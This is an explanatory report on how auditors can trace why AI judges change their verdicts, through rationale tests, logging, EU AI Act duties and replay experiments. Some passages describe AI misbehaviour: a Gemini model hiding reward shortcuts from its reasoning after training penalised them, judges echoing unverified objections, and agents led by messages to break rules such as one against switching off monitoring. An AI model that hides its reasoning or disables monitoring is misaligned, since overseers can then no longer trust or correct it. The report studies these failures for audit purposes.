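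- soundness, meaning that the evidence supports its claims and its conclusions follow from them
- coverage, meaning that it deals with the differences that matter between the two answers
- decision support, meaning that its verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three quality scores. A rationale that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.43, compared with 0.63 under an ordinary average, so high scores on two qualities cannot make up for a serious weakness in the third.

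Decision support assumes the worst case for every criterion the rationale doesn't settle. For general questions, the criteria are weighted 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a rationale for answer A establishes only that A is more correct. In the worst case, B is better on every other criterion, and the balance for A is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. The balance can range from −1 to 1, and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 gives a score of 0.30. If the rationale also establishes that A follows the instructions better, the balance is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 and the score rises to 0.60.

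The researchers sampled eight judgments of each pair of answers. They then trained the judge to favor right verdicts over wrong ones and, where all eight verdicts were right, the best-supported rationale over the worst. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 63.9% to 73.0% for a judge built on Llama 3.1 8B and from 65.2% to 71.5% for one built on Qwen3-8B. The judges also became less sensitive to answer order, although the training did not target this directly. The Llama judge gave the same verdict in both orders 74.2% of the time, up from 61.2%.

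Sun and colleagues then edited one answer in each of about 1,000 pairs to change an important point, for example by removing an error. Before training, the Llama judge's rationale reflected the edit in 64.5% of cases and repeated a claim that was no longer true in 34.0%. After training, the rates were 88.9% and 11.1%. For the Qwen judge, the first rate rose from 87.2% to 93.4% and the second fell from 30.5% to 7.3%.

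This is close to a faithfulness test, because it changes something and checks whether the rationale changes too. But it shows only that the rationale depends on the evidence. The researchers would also have had to track the verdict to show that it depends on the same evidence. They acknowledge that better rationales do not establish how the model reached its decision.

### Acting on the explanation

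Another way to test an explanation is to change the factor it cites and see whether the decision changes. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied this with explanations of decisions by rule-based systems, such as those that control access to software or eligibility for benefits. These systems are not AI judges, but their fixed rules allow a program to work out exactly which changes would reverse each decision.

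In one example, a family applied for public housing. Its assets were above the limit and it also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. A language model explained that the family's assets were too high, which was true. But if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be refused because of the home.

Changing the facts an explanation cites can reverse a refusal only if those facts include at least one from every independent reason for it. If there were two reasons and the explanation covers only one, the person would still be refused, even if the explanation is accurate. Arunkumar V collected 141,750 explanations from 20 language models. Some of these were for refusals with several reasons and fully covered at least one of them. In 37% of those cases, no change to the cited facts would have reversed the refusal.

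Three language models then graded 2,800 of the explanations on whether the reasons were correct and whether changing exactly the facts mentioned would get the request approved. The last two columns show how well each rating separated explanations that would work from those that would not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Grader | Explanations rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness | Correctness rating | Rating of whether acting would work |
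|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The graders may have been right to call an incomplete explanation correct, since its reasons could all be true. But their correctness ratings were also little better than chance at identifying explanations that named a real reason for the refusal. The question about consequences worked much better with GPT-6 Luna and Gemma, but only moderately well with Qwen. An auditor would therefore have to test a model on cases with known answers before using it for this.

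An auditor can test an AI judge's explanation by fixing the defect it cites and running the judge again. Suppose a judge first prefers answer A, then switches to B after a user objects that A gives no units, and cites the missing units as its reason. The auditor adds the units to A, keeps the objection in the prompt and reruns the second round several times. If the judge now prefers A, it was probably responding to the missing units. If it still switches to B and cites missing units, it is following the objection without checking whether the objection is true.

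In a third possible result, the judge still prefers B but gives a different reason. The original rationale may then have been an excuse, or the missing units may have been one of several defects that were each enough to make A lose. To distinguish these, the auditor can ask the judge for all its reasons and correct all the defects it lists together. In Arunkumar V's experiment, asking the models to list every rule that caused the refusal raised the share of explanations that would work by 14 to 61 percentage points for 14 of the 15 open models. The remaining model had little room to improve.

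### How training can hide a cause

Rationales can also become less informative when developers penalise their content. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied its penalty for taking shortcuts to the text of a model's reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but it did not necessarily take fewer. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

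The incident concerned shortcuts rather than changed verdicts, but something similar could happen to a judge. If developers penalised every rationale that cited the majority, the judge might learn to stop following the majority, or it might learn to follow it without saying so. The transcripts would look better either way, so auditors could tell which had happened only by comparing the verdicts the judge gives when it can and cannot see the votes.

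Rewarding good reasons carries a related risk, because a judge could learn which reasons score well and give them regardless of what caused its verdict. Neither Wang, Liu and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested for this directly. But leaving reasons out of the reward has a drawback too. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a judge on verdicts alone, the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Such reasons give an auditor little to check, although they may accurately reflect a judge that has stopped comparing the answers carefully.

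### What rationales are still good for

Despite these problems, an auditor should start with the rationale. It takes almost no effort to obtain, and it is often related to the evidence. Even before special training, the two judges in Sun and colleagues' experiment adjusted their rationales to most of the edits.

Rationales are most useful as a source of hypotheses, because a changed verdict could have dozens of causes and an auditor cannot test them all. If a rationale attributes the switch to the other reviewers' agreement, the auditor can rerun the judge without their votes. If it cites an error in line 4, the auditor can correct that line and rerun the judge. A rationale with nothing specific, such as "B is more detailed", is much less helpful, but it still suggests a test with answers of equal length.

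Reading many rationales together can reveal patterns that a single one would not. If a judge cites missing units in 40 of its changed verdicts, and half of those answers did give units, the auditor has found a fault without knowing how the judge works internally. A suspected cause is still worth testing even if none of the rationales mention it. In the experiments with hints, models failed to mention influences that the researchers themselves had put in the prompt.

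## What must be recorded to trace a change?

An auditor can rerun a judge without the other reviewers' votes only if the system saved the full prompt, including those votes. If it saved only the verdict from each round, the auditor can count the changed verdicts but cannot investigate why they changed.

### What each field can rule out

A verdict depends on the input, the evaluator, the random draw and the software that records the result. A useful record covers all four for every evaluator in every round. In the table, the parser is the code that extracts the verdict from the evaluator's reply, and the fallback value is what the software records when the parser finds no verdict.

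| What to save | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | A different model gave the second verdict |
| Full prompt | Somebody changed the instructions, the criteria or the item |
| Order of answers and peer messages | The answers or messages changed places |
| Sampling settings | A higher temperature made the judge less consistent |
| Raw output | The parser misread a clear verdict |
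| Parser result | The reply contained no readable verdict |
| Fallback value | The software supplied the verdict |
| Verdict probabilities | A tiny shift reversed a near-tie |
| Votes of the blind round | The panel already agreed before the judges saw one another's verdicts |

If both rounds used the same model version, an upgrade did not cause the verdict to change. If the versions differ, the upgrade may have caused it, but something else may have changed too. Identical sampling settings do not rule out noise, since judges can change their verdicts even at temperature zero. It also helps to record whether the judge computed a reply afresh or the service returned a stored one.

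Probabilities show how far a judge has moved, which the verdict alone does not. The verdict flips whether the judge's probability for answer A falls from 0.52 to 0.48 or from 0.95 to 0.05, but the second change is much larger. A fall from 0.95 to 0.55 is also large, although the verdict stays the same.

The record for a panel of judges should include every individual vote as well as the majority verdict. Without the individual votes, nobody can calculate how often the judges make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues used individual votes to explain why taking five votes instead of one from a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, raised its accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%. The gain was small because the errors of its repeated votes had a correlation of at least 0.94.

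### Why the exact version matters

Yang and colleagues also studied what happens when developers replace a judge. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. The judges chose between answers in three datasets (LLMBar, PandaLM and Chatbot Arena) and graded single answers in a fourth.

Some upgrades changed accuracy more than others. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, only two showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Both were for the upgrade from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B, which raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and also improved it on Chatbot Arena. No upgrade between MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points.

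The effect of an upgrade also depended on the task. Qwen3-32B beat Qwen3-1.7B by 21.5 points on LLMBar but scored one point lower on PandaLM. When the researchers added two judges from other developers, a different model came first on each of the three comparison datasets.

Many verdicts can change even when accuracy barely does. The researchers used McNemar's test, which compares the number of items that only the old judge got right with the number that only the new one got right. If the two numbers are similar, the test finds no significant difference, even if both are large. Two judges that are each right on 80% of two-way comparisons could disagree on as many as 40% of them. An auditor investigating a flip therefore needs the judge's exact version, even if the developer reports that the upgrade did not change accuracy.

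The exact version of a judge model can be hard to determine. Ayyagari requested the judges by general names rather than dated versions, so the provider could have changed the model behind a name. The service also reported a version with its replies, and that version stayed the same for each judge throughout the main experiment. Recording both the requested name and the reported version is a simple precaution.

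### Reconstructing the input

The record must include the full prompt, including instructions that users never see. *The Confident Liar* (2026) describes experiments in which one model graded the reasoning of other models in a debate. Before the grading, researchers rebuilt each debater's prompt from its role instructions, the background to the task and the question. Without the role instructions, the grader could not have checked whether the debater had followed them. Similarly, if a judge becomes stricter in round 2 because of new instructions to be strict, an auditor can't trace the change to those instructions unless someone saved them.

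The order of the answers can change a verdict even when the judge is fairly accurate. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, swapping the answers changed 32.0% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts on LLMBar and 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's. If software randomises the order in each round, "A" may refer to a different answer each time. The record must therefore show which answer each letter stood for in each round, or the auditor could mistake a changed label for a changed preference.

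In a debate, each judge sees every verdict except its own, so each sees a different set of messages. In a seven-judge panel split four to three, a judge in the majority sees three votes for each side, while a judge in the minority sees four votes against it and two for it. Shu could therefore identify six flips by judges who had seen a tie and exclude them when calculating how many flips followed the majority. In the version with random votes, Shu had also saved the random number generator's settings, so the votes each judge had seen could be reconstructed.

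### When the software supplies the verdict

A judge can write a sensible reply that the parser cannot read. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its verdicts in free text, and the parser failed on about 24% of them. For the main experiment, Ayyagari required structured output, which limits the verdict field to A, B or a tie. This makes verdicts much easier to parse, but it may force a judge to pick an option when it would otherwise have declined to choose.

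In Yang and colleagues' debate experiment, the software recorded unreadable first-round replies as A. Accuracy rose by 24 to 32 points in four debates between a small Qwen3 model and a much stronger judge, but by 0.5 to 5 points when the judges came from the same family or were both strong.

This pattern could mean that weak judges learned from strong ones. But small models may also produce more unreadable replies, in which case the fallback rule would have lowered their first-round accuracy and exaggerated the improvement. The weaker judge may also have simply adopted the stronger one's verdicts. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% together, almost the same as GLM-5.1's 90.0% alone. Without the raw replies, only a new run could show how often the fallback rule applied. The researchers recommend that future studies save raw replies, parser results and the verdicts from every round before anyone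 interprets a change in accuracy as an effect of debate.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. A judge compares two answers, A and B, to each of 100 questions in two rounds. In round 1, the parser cannot read 20 of the judge's replies and records them all as A. In round 2, it can read every reply.

| Round 1 reply | Round 2 reply | Questions | Recorded as a flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
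| Readable | Same verdict | 72 | No |
| Readable | Other verdict | 8 | Yes |
| Unreadable, recorded as A | A | 8 | No |
| Unreadable, recorded as A | B | 12 | Yes |

The record contains 20 flips, but only 8 are confirmed changes in the judge's verdict. The fallback rule produced the other 12. The judge's verdict may have changed on some of the 20 questions with at least one unreadable verdict, so the true number of changes could be from 8 to 28. The best estimate of the flip rate is 10%, based on the 80 questions with two readable verdicts.

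Recorded accuracy can mislead in the same way. If the round 2 verdicts on those 20 questions are all correct, and four of the eight real flips are corrective and four are corrupting, recorded accuracy rises by 12 points. The whole increase comes from replacing the automatic A with the judge's actual verdict.

A rule that keeps the previous verdict has the opposite effect, because it can never record a flip. If both rules apply, as in Yang and colleagues' software, the record may show a burst of changes after round 1 and stability afterwards, a pattern that a successful debate could also produce. The software should record "unreadable" as a separate result and store any fallback value in its own field.

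### Unreadable replies are not a random sample

Leaving out unreadable replies avoids false flips but can skew the sample toward less contested cases. When Shu's judges debated whether programs were correct, a program dropped out as soon as one judge's reply was unreadable. In the first debate round, 277 of the 600 programs dropped out, and these were much more contested than the 323 that remained.

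| Blind-round result | Programs dropped | Programs kept |
|---|---|---|
| One vote from reversal | 31.1% | 3.7% |
| All seven judges agreed | 9.0% | 38.7% |
| Majority verdict was right | 70.8% | 92.0% |

Only 291 of the 600 programs had readable verdicts in every round, and the judges fully agreed on a larger share of these from the start. Comparing all 600 programs in the blind round with only these 291 after the debate would therefore exaggerate how much the judges converged. Full agreement would appear to rise from 25.0% to 93.8%, an increase of 68.8 points. Among the 291 programs alone, the increase was 55.7 points, about 13 points less.

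One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, gave unreadable replies on 256 of the 277 dropped programs. The link between dropped and contested programs may therefore depend heavily on how that judge responds to difficult cases. Shu required the verdict on the first line and limited replies to 400 tokens, so perhaps the judge sometimes began with its reasoning and ran out of tokens. Such explanations are hard to check because the stored debate records contain verdicts and excerpts instead of complete replies.

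Shu repeated the analysis without Doubao and found almost the same convergence. Excluding Doubao increased the number of programs with complete records only from 291 to 298, presumably because programs dropped in the first debate round never entered the later ones. The check shows that the result does not depend on Doubao's votes, but it provides little information about the contested programs that dropped out.

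An auditor should compare the same items in both rounds and report separately how many were unreadable and how divided the judges had been on those items. Shu also suggests using repeated parser failures as an easy way to find items that need an outside check or a human reviewer.

### What a complete log leaves open

Even a perfect log only records what happened. If the second prompt added both votes for B and an argument against A, an auditor cannot tell from the log which of them made the judge switch, or whether it would have switched without either.

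Commercial services may withhold a model's full reasoning or provide only a summary. They may also withhold probabilities, as Kumaran and colleagues found with o1-preview. Repeated runs can partly replace the missing probabilities, but they cost more and measure the judge's current behavior, which may have changed since the original verdict.

The old judge may also no longer be available. Ayyagari planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an earlier version, but the platform withdrew the earlier one during the study. Providers can change hardware or software without changing the model's name, so the same version label does not guarantee the same behaviour. Regularly running the judge on a fixed set of items would help detect such changes, but not identify their source.

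Privacy limits what a company should keep. An essay grader's prompts may contain students' names and personal experiences, and a hiring tool's prompts may contain entire job applications. A company could store a hash of each prompt, a short code calculated from the text, instead of the text itself. Matching hashes would show that two prompts were almost certainly identical, but nobody could rerun the judge on a prompt using only its hash.

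Small experiments need little storage. The reasoning excerpts shown to the judges in Shu's experiment would have taken up only about 30 megabytes even if all 600 programs had stayed in for three debate rounds. A service that issues a million verdicts a day and keeps 10 kilobytes for each would add about 10 gigabytes a day. To store less, it could keep full records only for appeals, changed verdicts and a random sample of the rest, but it would have to keep the first-round records until it knew which verdicts had changed.

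### What EU law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, the duties to keep logs and explain decisions cover only AI systems classified as high-risk. As of December 2026, the logging duties do not yet apply.

Under *Article 6* of the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it belongs to a category in Annex III or serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The areas in Annex III include education, recruitment, credit and the administration of justice, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An AI judge that grades exams or ranks job applicants could therefore be high-risk, but one that only compares chatbots for a leaderboard or scores answers during training probably would not be.

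A system in these areas can qualify for an exception if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a later assessment. A judge that checks whether an application is complete might qualify. A judge that suggests a grade to a teacher is a less clear case, because the suggestion may strongly influence the result. A system that profiles people cannot qualify. The Commission had to issue guidelines on these rules by February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared only in May.

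*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other systems, it does not specifically mention raw replies, parser results or fallback values, so a log might meet the legal requirement without helping to explain why a verdict changed.

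Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. Article 19 gives the system's provider a similar duty, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. If a student appealed after seven months, the school might already have deleted the record of the first verdict.

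*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough when people and AI work together, because failures can also come from unclear roles or poor human oversight. For an appeal, the log would also need to record who reviewed the judge's verdict, what they saw and whether they changed the result.

*Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most kinds of Annex III system. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A school might be able to meet such a request by describing how it used a judge's score, without knowing why the score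 changed between rounds.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on classification and logging to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. The Act will apply to systems already on the market by those dates only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

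The regulation did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for existing systems also seems to apply to Article 86. The right therefore probably has little practical effect yet. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, its impact will probably remain limited even after that, partly because the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, already contains an equivalent right.

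## How can replaying a round show what caused a change?

An auditor who suspects that part of a judge's prompt changed the verdict can replay the round without that part and see whether the verdict still changes.

A transcript alone is a poor guide to what caused a change. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, score a model's influence by how often other models move towards its previous position. This helps describe a debate, but Shu's judges moved towards the majority on a second look even when they couldn't see its votes, so the score would have credited the majority with influence it didn't have. Language models don't reliably identify causes from a transcript either. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, cites a benchmark of failed AI agents where the best accuracy at naming the step that caused the failure was about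 14%.

### Restoring the round and changing one thing

A replay has four steps:

1. Restore everything the judge had in its prompt, including the instructions, its own earlier replies and the other judges' messages in their original order.
2. Run the round several times without changes. This measures the noise and shows whether the restored round behaves like the recorded one.
3. Change one thing, for example by deleting the votes.
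4. Run the altered round just as often and compare the results.

Shah's software does this for agents that carry out tasks in several steps. It can resample a step, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier context or switch to another model. Resampling changes only the random draw, so it serves as the baseline. The software also reports how often a replayed step matches the recorded one, because commercial models do not replay exactly even at temperature zero. A local model replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

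The judge also has to regenerate everything that comes after the change. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a small reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They picked 40 cases where the model followed the hint without mentioning it. Then they removed the hint, pasted in the beginning of the old reasoning and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the old reasoning they pasted in, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. So if an auditor deletes the votes but keeps what the judge wrote after reading them, the votes can still affect the verdict.

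If the auditor redraws round 1 of a long debate, every later round is written afresh too. An unimportant early step can then seem decisive, because redrawing it gives the important later step another chance to go differently. Shah's solution is to look for the latest step at which a redraw still clearly changes the outcome, since the outcome is more or less settled after that.

Measuring the effect from verdicts alone takes many runs. If a judge gives verdict B about half the time, ten runs of each version leave a margin of error of roughly 44 percentage points on the difference in how often the two versions produce B. With 100 runs of each, the margin is still about 14 points.

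### The log-probability margin

A more sensitive measure uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the two verdicts:

m = log p(new verdict) − log p(old verdict)

The margin m is positive when the model favours the new verdict and negative when it favours the old one. With natural logarithms, increasing m by 1 multiplies the odds of the new verdict by about 2.7.

Suppose a judge chose A in the blind round and B after seeing two votes and an argument. An auditor replays the second round in four versions, with these invented results:

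| What the judge sees | p(A) | p(B) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and argument | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Argument only | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Votes only | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.39 |

Both the votes and the argument affected the margin, which falls by 0.81 without the votes, by 1.79 without the argument and by 3.58 without both. An auditor who compared only the verdicts could miss both effects, because B remains the more probable verdict when only one of the two is removed.

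If the judge gives its verdict first, one run of each version is enough to measure the margin, apart from small computational differences. If it writes a rationale first, the verdict probabilities depend on that rationale. The auditor can average them over many rationales, or can add the opening of the verdict line directly after the prompt and read the probabilities there. The second method takes less compute, but it measures the judge's preference before it writes a rationale, and the final verdict may differ.

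### A detailed example with debating models

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) used the second method to study how messages from other models change a model's answer. The models answered questions rather than grading them, so its figures don't measure how often judges change their verdicts, but the methods would work on judges too.

The researchers tested three open models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, on 2,400 questions. The questions were divided equally among knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgment, and safety, such as whether to refuse a request. Because 700 of the questions had no reference answer, a change on those could show influence but not improvement.

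Three copies of the same model first answered each question independently. In three further rounds, each copy saw its own previous reply and those of the other two. In the control condition, called reflection, each copy got the same message without the others' replies, so it took a second look at its own reply in each round.

### When the new answer appears

Batra and colleagues collected the replies in which a model changed its answer, cut off the reasoning at various points, and forced the model to answer immediately. The table shows how often the answer forced after the model had read the prompt, but before it had written any reasoning, matched its eventual answer.

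| Model | Changes in debate | Changes in reflection | Average difference on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% | 40.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% | 15.6 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% | 35.9 points |

The last column covers only questions where answers changed in both conditions, so the gap is not just a result of debate changing answers on different questions. When models kept their answer, the forced answer matched it 97% to 99% of the time.

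Batra and colleagues conclude that much of the reasoning written in a debate elaborates on an answer the model has already selected. This seems right for about half to two thirds of the changes, but the models may still have been responding to arguments, since they had just read the other models' reasoning. That reasoning may have influenced their answers in the way that their own reasoning does in reflection. The result gives auditors another reason not to treat a rationale as the cause of the verdict that follows it.

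Two further controls, run only on Qwen, replaced the missing reasoning with other text. Repeating a neutral sentence about working carefully made little difference, and the match was 62.9% in debate and 15.6% in reflection. So the gap between debate and reflection doesn't depend on how much text separates the prompt from the answer. Reasoning about a different question almost closed the gap, with a match of 52.6% in debate and 48.0% in reflection.

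The researchers conclude from the second control that unrelated reasoning largely removes the effect. But the rate in debate fell by only 13 points, so most of the new answers there could still be recovered, and the rate in reflection rose by 26 points. Perhaps the unrelated text made the model less likely to keep its old answer. Many of the questions had only two options, so a model that dropped its old answer would have to give the new one.

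### What in the message moves the answer

In another test, Batra and colleagues took cases where at least one other model disagreed and showed the receiving model only part of the others' replies. For Qwen, the final answers alone moved the margin by 0.59 compared with no replies. The reasoning without the final-answer line moved it by 1.31, and the full replies moved it by 1.95. Reasoning made up 69% of the sum of the answer-only and reasoning-only effects. That share was 60% for Gemma, and 66% to 70% for all three models on the questions about values.

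The researchers removed only the line with the final answer, so the remaining reasoning may still have revealed the other model's vote. Some of the influence credited to the reasoning may therefore have come from knowing that vote.

They also changed who seemed to have written a message. In one test, they swapped the receiving model's earlier reply with another model's, so each text appeared under the other's label. In a second test, they added a short description introducing the other model as a professor or a member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. The table shows how far each change moved the margin towards the text in question.

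| Change | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label another model's text as the model's own | 0.75 | 1.09 | 1.30 |
| Move the text to another place in the prompt | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Professor instead of ordinary person | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Strong record instead of poor record | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.91 |

The label mattered far more than the position. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a model favours a visible answer only if the prompt presents it as the model's own. An auditor who restores a round must therefore keep each message's label as well as its text.

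The stated record mattered more than the title for all three models, which gave a professor with a poor record less weight than a source with no description. In *Jagged Judges*, too, an expert's title added little to a counterargument. The comparison is slightly uneven, because a strong and a poor record are further apart than a professor and an ordinary person. To correct for this, the researchers took the internal differences that the descriptions produced, scaled them to the same size, and copied them from one run to another. The record still had about 1.4 times the effect of the title for Gemma, 4 times for Qwen and 14 times for Llama.

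### Blocking the route inside the model

With an open model, an auditor can also leave the message in the prompt but stop the model from reading it. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens when processing each token. Batra and colleagues blocked all attention from later tokens to the messages of the models that disagreed. They then compared the resulting change in the margin with the change caused by replacing those messages with neutral text of the same length.

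The block removed 132% of the messages' influence in Llama and 117% in Gemma, but only 80% in Qwen, probably because only 8 of Qwen's 32 layers use ordinary attention. The other 24 carry information forward in a running summary, which an attention block cannot interrupt. A separate test supports this explanation. In it, information about a message's source stayed at its original position through more layers in Qwen than in the other models. However, the comparison covers only three models, and they differ in many ways.

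The researchers take the figures above 100% to mean that the block removed all the influence. The figures also show that blocking a message differs from replacing it. If the block overshoots in Qwen as well, the other layers may carry more than a fifth of the influence.

Most of the influence also reached the answer indirectly. When the researchers blocked attention to the messages only from the position where the model chooses its answer, they removed about 20% to 30% of the influence, because tokens in between already carried information from the messages. An auditor who only wants to know whether a message mattered should therefore delete or replace it, which works with any architecture. Blocking attention helps locate the route the influence took but can miss part of it.

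### What twelve rounds do to independence

Batra and colleagues also ran twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. Of the groups whose three copies had disagreed at the start, 94% to 99% were unanimous by the end of the debate, compared with about 36% after reflection. On the disputed questions with reference answers, the three copies were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes after debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection.

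Even after three rounds, debate produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than reflection did. For Qwen and Gemma, debate was about one point more accurate than the initial majority vote. The gain for Llama was smaller and could be due to chance. Most groups that started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous settled on the answer that two copies had given at the start.

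A replay may need to begin before the round in which the verdict changed. If a judge changes its verdict in round 5 after seeing two other judges agree, those two may have agreed only because one of them copied the other in round 2. Replaying round 5 without their votes shows whether those votes changed the judge's verdict. To find out why the two agreed, the auditor also has to replay the earlier rounds.

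### Why reasoning mattered less to the code judges

Reasoning accounted for 69% of the influence Batra and colleagues measured on Qwen, but only 8% of the increase in agreement among Shu's code judges and 7% of the changed answers in Hao and colleagues' experiment. Part of the gap arises because the two smaller figures are shares of a total that includes the effect of the second look, whereas Batra and colleagues measure influence from a baseline without other models' replies. Excluding that effect, reasoning accounts for 41% of the increase in agreement among Shu's judges and 27% of the changed answers in Hao and colleagues' experiment.

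The order of the comparisons explains little of the rest. If Batra and colleagues had added reasoning after the votes, as the other two experiments did, the reasoning would have moved Qwen's margin from 0.59 to 1.95, which is 70% of the total.

A more important difference is probably what each experiment measures. The margin reflects any shift on any question. Agreement among Shu's judges increases only when the last dissenting judge on a program changes its verdict, and with votes alone the judges already disagreed on only about a tenth of the programs. Reasoning may have strengthened many verdicts without changing them.

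The tasks and models differed too. Shu used a mixed panel of judges that saw only short excerpts of each rationale, while Batra and colleagues used copies of one model that saw full replies. Some models also hardly change their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), 92% to 97% of final answers matched the initial ones. Even when another model was told to disagree, the probability of the original answer fell by only 2.5 percentage points for Qwen3.8-27B and 3.9 for Inkling.

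None of these experiments isolates the effect of the reasoning's content. Shu suggests two controls that could help: text of the same length, and rationales shuffled between items. If a judge's verdict shifts just as much when it is given a rationale about another program, the argument itself did not cause the shift.

### When several causes are each enough

Replays that remove one thing at a time can miss a cause when another cause would have been enough. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time suggests that neither broke it. The paper discusses parts of a neural network, but the same problem applies to messages. If three reviewers each give a sufficient reason to choose B, the verdict is still B after any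 one of their messages is removed.

The table shows what an auditor would see in four simple cases with messages X, Y and Z.

| What changes the verdict | Result of removing one message |
|---|---|
| X alone | Only removing X restores the old verdict |
| Either X or Y | No single removal restores it |
| X and Y together | Removing either one restores it |
| X together with Y or Z | Only removing X restores it |

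The first and last cases look the same, so the auditor also has to show the judge each message alone to tell them apart. X is enough by itself to change the verdict in the first case but not in the last.

*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) combines two tests. It measures how much support for a decision falls when a message is removed, and how much support the message adds when it is the only one present. The method then shortlists up to eight messages and tests every combination of them, at most 256. Chidichimo tried this on conversations that led AI agents to break a rule, such as one against switching off monitoring. When three interchangeable messages supported the violation, removing the most important one still left violations in 99% of cases, while removing the group selected by the method left them in 10%.

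Such redundancy was also common when agents wrote their own messages. In a simulated software task, it accounted for 61% of the 485 violations that Chidichimo could analyse. A panel whose members repeat one another's arguments probably has the same problem. The method was less reliable at finding complete explanations than at finding removals that worked, especially where several messages were necessary together. An auditor may therefore restore the old verdict without finding everything that contributed to the new one.

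Removing information can also undo a good decision. Chidichimo applied the method to recorded votes in Among Us, a game where players try to vote out hidden impostors. Removing the selected information cut repeats of correct votes from 92% to 54%. It also cut repeats of wrong votes from 89% to 39%, but 63% of the new votes still went against an innocent player. A replay shows what a verdict depended on, but the auditor still has to judge whether that was a good reason.

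Removal tests miss information that supported a verdict if the judge would have given the same verdict without it. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) treats information as influential only if the answer changes when it is removed, and notes that this measures whether the answer depends on the information, not what the model uses internally. Dependence is often the right measure for auditing a changed verdict, but if the verdict stays the same after the information is removed, that doesn't show that the judge ignored it.

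### Dividing the credit

When causes overlap or depend on each other, their separate effects do not add up to the total. In the invented example, removing the votes and the argument separately lowers the margin by 0.81 and 1.79, a total of 2.60, but removing both lowers it by 3.58. Adding each one separately to a prompt with neither raises the margin by 1.79 and 2.77, a total of 4.56. In Batra and colleagues' experiment, the separate effects of answers and reasoning added up to roughly the full effect for Qwen, 0.69 less than the full effect for Llama and 0.43 more for Gemma.

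Shah divides the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. In the invented example, the votes add 1.79 if they come first and 0.81 if they come second, so their value is 1.30. The argument's value is 2.28, and the two values add up to the full 3.58. The number of orders grows quickly with more causes, so Shah's software samples them. In an artificial test with two steps that had to fail together, the software assigned those steps almost equal credit, 0.44 and 0.45, and assigned an irrelevant third step about zero.

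Shapley values do not show how causes work together. Each of two votes gets half the credit whether either one alone would change the verdict or both are needed. An auditor who wants to prevent the change needs to know which is the case, because removing one vote is enough only if both are needed.

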